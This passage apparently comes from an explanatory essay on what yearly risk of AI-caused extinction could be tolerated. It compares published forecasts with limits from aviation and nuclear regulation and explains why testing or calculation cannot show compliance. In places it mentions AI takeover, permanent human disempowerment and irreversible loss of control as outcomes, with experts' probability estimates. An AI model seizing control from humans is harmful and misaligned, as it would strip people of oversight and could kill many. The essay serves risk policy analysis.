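A ten-year wait would therefore keep about 94% of the value. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and offers the cut-offs for use at that point. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include pauses. After Houlden found an error in the original code, a correction in August 2025 reported that some pauses were optimal.

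Bostrom's model probably overstates the cost of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The model also spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. If the same formula used 0.75%, a launch that starts at 20% risk should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait should be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

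Counting future people lengthens the wait further. Individual deaths don't end humanity, so waiting threatens its long-term survival only through the chance that something else causes extinction first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the launch risk. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year and the background risk is one in 14,000 a year, the upper bound for natural causes, the launch should wait until its risk falls below 0.07%. Starting from 20%, that takes 54 years. With a background risk of one in 1,000 a year, the wait is 29 years and the final risk is 0.9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who care only about their own survival would accept more.

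Jones's model includes people born later, but it gives the welfare of everyone alive in a century only about 14% of the weight of today's population. As that discount disappears, the tolerable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction then counts as a larger loss. If AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk instead rises above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. The 90% figure assumes that without AI the death rate would never improve, even over thousands of years.

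Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says this could lower the cut-offs.

### A justified risk is not a negligible one

Kent partly accepted the objection about benefits in the collider dispute. Physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a chance of disaster as low as 10<sup>−15</sup>. A limit that ignores benefits may therefore be too strict. But the collider's defenders had argued that the risk was negligible, and Kent adds that a cost-benefit argument can't show that, only that a risk is worth taking.

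For AI, the borrowed limit can serve as the default, with ALARP applied below it. A developer who wants to exceed the limit because of AI's benefits should have to show a public authority that most of those benefits could not be obtained with safer technology or after a delay. The developer should also have to state the expected number of deaths. In Jones's model, a 1.9% risk is acceptable in return for 10% growth when γ is 3, and that risk implies 158 million expected deaths.

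## Compare the limit with estimates of AI risk, and ask whether compliance could be shown

Most published estimates of extinction risk from AI are far above most of the limits derived so far. Even if the true risk were much lower, a developer would struggle to prove it, because neither tests nor calculations can yet establish probabilities as small as the stricter limits require.

### From a forecast to a yearly figure

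Forecasters usually give a probability for a longer period, such as "by 2100". If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly probability of

p = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/T</sup>

Here 1 − P is the chance of getting through the whole period, and its T-th root is the chance of getting through one year. When P is small, the annual probability is approximately P/T. Over 75 years, the 2% and 12% that Noetel quoted for a catastrophe by 2100 become 2.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup> and 1.7 × 10<sup>−3</sup> a year. A 10% chance within ten years becomes about 1% a year.

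Reports of these estimates sometimes change or omit the period they cover. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him but then gives the deadline as 2030, which would raise the yearly figure from 1% to 2.4%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but it gives no period, so the estimate can't be converted to a yearly figure.

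The formula also doesn't show how the risk changes over time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four AI models forecast the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. Their median forecasts are 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Dividing the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe through the later of two dates by the chance of avoiding it through the earlier date, then taking the root as before, gives the yearly risk between them. For 2031 to 2050, the first step gives 0.94 / 0.9953 = 0.944.

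| Period | Chance of an AI catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 1.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| After that, to the end of 2030 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 2031 to 2050 | 2.9 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| 2051 to 2100 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |

The average for the whole period is 1.7 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, 17 times the forecast for the next 12 months. The first row is the right one for judging whether AI meets a yearly limit now, and the third for judging whether it will keep meeting it.

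### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Many estimates of AI risk are for outcomes other than extinction. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, and people could survive a permanent loss of control over their future. For forecasts that run to 2100, the annual figures below assume a period of 78 years if the forecast was made in 2022 and 75 years otherwise.

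| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 4.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 3.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 5% by 2100 | 6.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% by 2100 | 3.8 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
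| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Over 10% in ten years | Over 10<sup>−2</sup> |

The first row comes from a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave the same outcome a 20% probability, or about 3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> a year. The next two rows are median answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

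The expert panel's estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are upper bounds on the chance of extinction, because they cover any catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, including extinction.

The AI safety leaders' figure of 25% is the median answer of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Most had already decided that the danger deserves their attention, so they are not a representative sample of experts. One of them put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment more likely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in literal extinction. If the whole 25% referred to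 takeovers, the chance of extinction would be about 6%, or 9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> a year.

Statements from the laboratories need the same care. According to Axios, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute cites this as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano added that most people could die if that happened but gave no probability, so the statement can't be converted into a value of p.

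### How far the estimates exceed the limits

The table divides three estimates of extinction by five of the derived limits.

| Limit on p | Superforecasters | AI experts | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, aviation, all failure conditions | meets it | meets it | 12 times over |
| 10<sup>−4</sup>, British limit for the public | meets it | 4 times over | 100 times over |
| 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, American nuclear accident objective | 100 times over | 780 times over | 21,000 times over |
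| 10<sup>−8</sup>, Russell | 4,900 times over | 39,000 times over | 1 million times over |
| 1.2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, British F-N line at −1 | 40 million times over | 320 million times over | 9 billion times over |

The sceptics' estimate of 1.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, the lowest of any group, would meet both limits in the top two rows, the British limit for workers (10<sup>−3</sup>), the American core damage target (10<sup>−4</sup>) and the Supreme Court's petrol example (2.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>). Most of these are poor precedents for AI. The limit for the British public is a better match, but British nuclear regulators also cap the risk of accidents that kill 100 or more people at 10<sup>−5</sup> a year for each site, and the sceptics' estimate is slightly above that.

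Some individual estimates were much lower. Excluding seven who answered zero, about one in twenty forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million or less. One in a million by 2100 is about 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> a year, which would meet the EPA's cancer goal and almost meet Russell's limit. Whether AI meets the limits in the middle of the range therefore depends on whose estimate one accepts.

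### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements in the tournament differed widely. A quarter of AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave almost zero.

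A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold, yet with a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, so the results can't show which group's extinction estimates are more accurate.

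They also suspect the estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Some forecasters share part of this doubt. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Hinton recently called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

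The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that risk managers often have to use rough, disputed probabilities from expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Neither group had a large statistical trial, but the engineers were still worth listening to. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress. That is true of forecasts that resolve soon, but it doesn't answer the point about rare events.

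One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Another reader pointed out that a forecast takes into account what people will do about the danger. If everyone expected a mission to deflect an asteroid to succeed, the forecast chance of impact would be near zero, but cancelling the mission would be a mistake. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel similarly expected early disasters to lead to protective laws, so their estimates are too low for a world without such laws.

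The disagreement is mostly about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom, whereas Price places it on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could kill everyone. Someone who borrows a limit from aviation has already largely accepted that AI developers bear the burden, because an aircraft manufacturer must show that a design is safe before anyone may fly in it.

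On that view, unreliable estimates weaken the developer's case more than the critic's. If the AI experts' median were 100 times too high, the true figure would be 3.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, still about eight times the American nuclear objective and 390 times Russell's limit. A developer who says the risk is below 10<sup>−8</sup> needs evidence for that number, and general distrust of forecasts isn't evidence for it.

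### What testing can show

The most direct evidence would be a long period of safe operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how long it would have to be. If a program has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and the tester had no earlier view of its reliability, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

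t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. A billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, therefore give only an even chance of another billion. Supporting aviation's limit of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour takes roughly that many failure-free hours. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991), estimates that testing a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights would also take about 114,000 years, even with ten copies on test at once.

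AI developers can run far more copies than that. A million copies of a model would complete a billion hours in six weeks. This is useful for testing for failures that involve only one copy, such as giving a user instructions for making a weapon. But the calculation assumes that the test resembles real use, and nobody can safely stage the conditions in which AI might kill everyone. The copies also share flaws, so none of them would reveal a danger that arises only in situations the testers never thought of.

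If the formula is applied to all the world's AI, ten years of advanced AI without an extinction would support only an even chance of surviving another ten. By the same formula, supporting a limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> a year would take about a million years without an extinction, several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers first find the faults that cause errors most often. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. A repair may also add a new fault.

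A developer might instead point to its methods, which have produced safe models before. If all n earlier products have succeeded, and there is no other evidence, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, the next would therefore still have a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers build new models to do new things.

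Adding backup programs would not reduce the testing needed, because showing that their errors are independent enough would take as much testing as showing directly that the system is safe. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written programs that vote on a decision every second, each giving a wrong answer once in a million decisions. If their errors are independent, the system fails with a probability of about 10<sup>−8</sup> an hour. If the errors tend to coincide, the probability could be as high as 10<sup>−2</sup> an hour, a million times higher. Experiments have found that separate teams make some of the same mistakes, since an input that is hard for one program is often hard for the others.

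### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

If testing can't establish a tiny probability, a developer can try to calculate one. Ord and colleagues show why the result can't be taken at face value. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The developer's calculation gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that it comes to 10<sup>−12</sup>.

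1. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw.
2. If it does, there is a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe.
3. The second term is 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>.
4. The total is just over 10<sup>−6</sup>, a million times the calculated figure.

Lowering the calculated probability from 10<sup>−12</sup> to 10<sup>−20</sup> would barely change the total probability, because the chance of a flaw in the calculation limits how low the total can go. A physicist at CERN spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that its collider would create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such a figure is far greater than the figure itself.

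A rate of one flawed argument in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospitals make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives are at stake. Dar and colleagues' bound on the risk from the Brookhaven collider depends on about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the safety case had ignored the bias that arises because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction.

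For AI, one can use the forecasts as a rough guide to the risk if a safety argument fails. Multiplying them by the chance of a flaw gives the floor on p:

| Yearly risk if the argument fails | Floor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw | Floor with a 1-in-10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, superforecasters | 4.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 4.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, AI experts | 3.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
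| 10<sup>−2</sup>, Hubinger | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> |

Every floor in the table is above Russell's limit. The right-hand column seems more realistic for a field as young as AI safety, and none of its values meets the American nuclear objective. The true floors may be higher, because the forecasters averaged over futures where safety methods work and futures where they don't.

Independent arguments lower the floor. If a second argument also rules out the catastrophe, and has its own one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the catastrophe can happen only if both arguments are flawed. This lowers the floor in the worked example from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup>, and a third argument would lower it to 10<sup>−12</sup>. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at CERN for combining arguments like this. Its three arguments are that such black holes would evaporate, that stable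 ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that any dangerous kind would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Three AI safety arguments that all rely on the same tests of the same model wouldn't be independent.

One might object that this argument would make even dropping a pencil seem too risky, since nobody can completely rule out that it will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to itself, and find that even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong, a reported risk of 10<sup>−9</sup> should still rise to about 10<sup>−7</sup>.

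### How aviation and nuclear power manage

Aviation regulators require a failure probability of one in a billion per flight-hour, although no test can confirm it. For software, they mostly check how engineers wrote it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, criticise regulators for requiring a very low failure probability, accepting that nobody can prove it, and certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability because those methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

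The method has nevertheless worked well. Suppose tests could only show that each of an airliner's 100 critical systems fails catastrophically less than once in 10,000 hours. If the systems were no better than that, airlines flying 50 million hours a year would have 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They had eight in 2025. The evidence for the true failure rate came from decades of flying, during which engineers changed designs in small steps, investigated crashes and kept what worked. But even a long record can mislead. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

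Nuclear engineers limit the reliability they require of any one system. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, could fail in no more than one in 1,000 emergencies, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Littlewood and Strigini give a limit of one in ten million for the plant's protection system. The two figures are compatible if other equipment reduces the chance of failure by a further factor of 10,000. Testers can check a one-in-1,000 claim by simulating a few thousand emergencies.

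Little of this carries over to AI. Developers can't learn from a series of extinctions as engineers learned from crashes, and a new model may differ greatly from the last. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Engineers can offer such guarantees for systems that people designed part by part, but AI developers train their systems on data and can't fully explain how those systems work. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI.

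### What AI risk models offer

Touzet and colleagues describe AI risk modelling as still at an early stage. A full model would trace each step from a dangerous ability to the resulting deaths and estimate the probability of each. Published models tend to cover one danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out some of the steps. They also tend to neglect how one step affects the probability of another. If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, a model that treats them as independent gives a one in 10,000 chance that both fail, but the true chance is one in 100 if whatever defeats one also defeats the other.

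Wisakanto and colleagues offer developers a workbook for making such estimates. Assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, because there is too little history to support an exact probability. They then record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that an average time between failures is of little use for a system that can fail in new ways.

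Campos and colleagues propose turning a risk tolerance into pairs of measurements, one of what a model can do and one of how well its safeguards work. For example, experts might judge which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of breaching a large company by ten percentage points. Once a model can do that task, the developer must show that its safeguards stop a set share of attempts. Staff can test both, but the link between the measurements and the tolerance still depends on expert judgement.

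Such tools can show that a risk is too high. If assessors place it between 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−3</sup> a year, it exceeds Russell's limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> even if their estimate is 1,000 times too high. But the tools can't show that a risk is below the limit, because the chance of a mistake in the model is much larger than 10<sup>−8</sup>.

Littlewood and Strigini write that when a system can't be shown to meet its limit, society can use it with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly set a looser limit, at least at first. They regard setting a looser limit as a political decision about acceptable risk, and say engineers shouldn't disguise it by stretching the evidence. A regulator who adopted 10<sup>−8</sup> for AI today would face the same choice, because no developer could show compliance.
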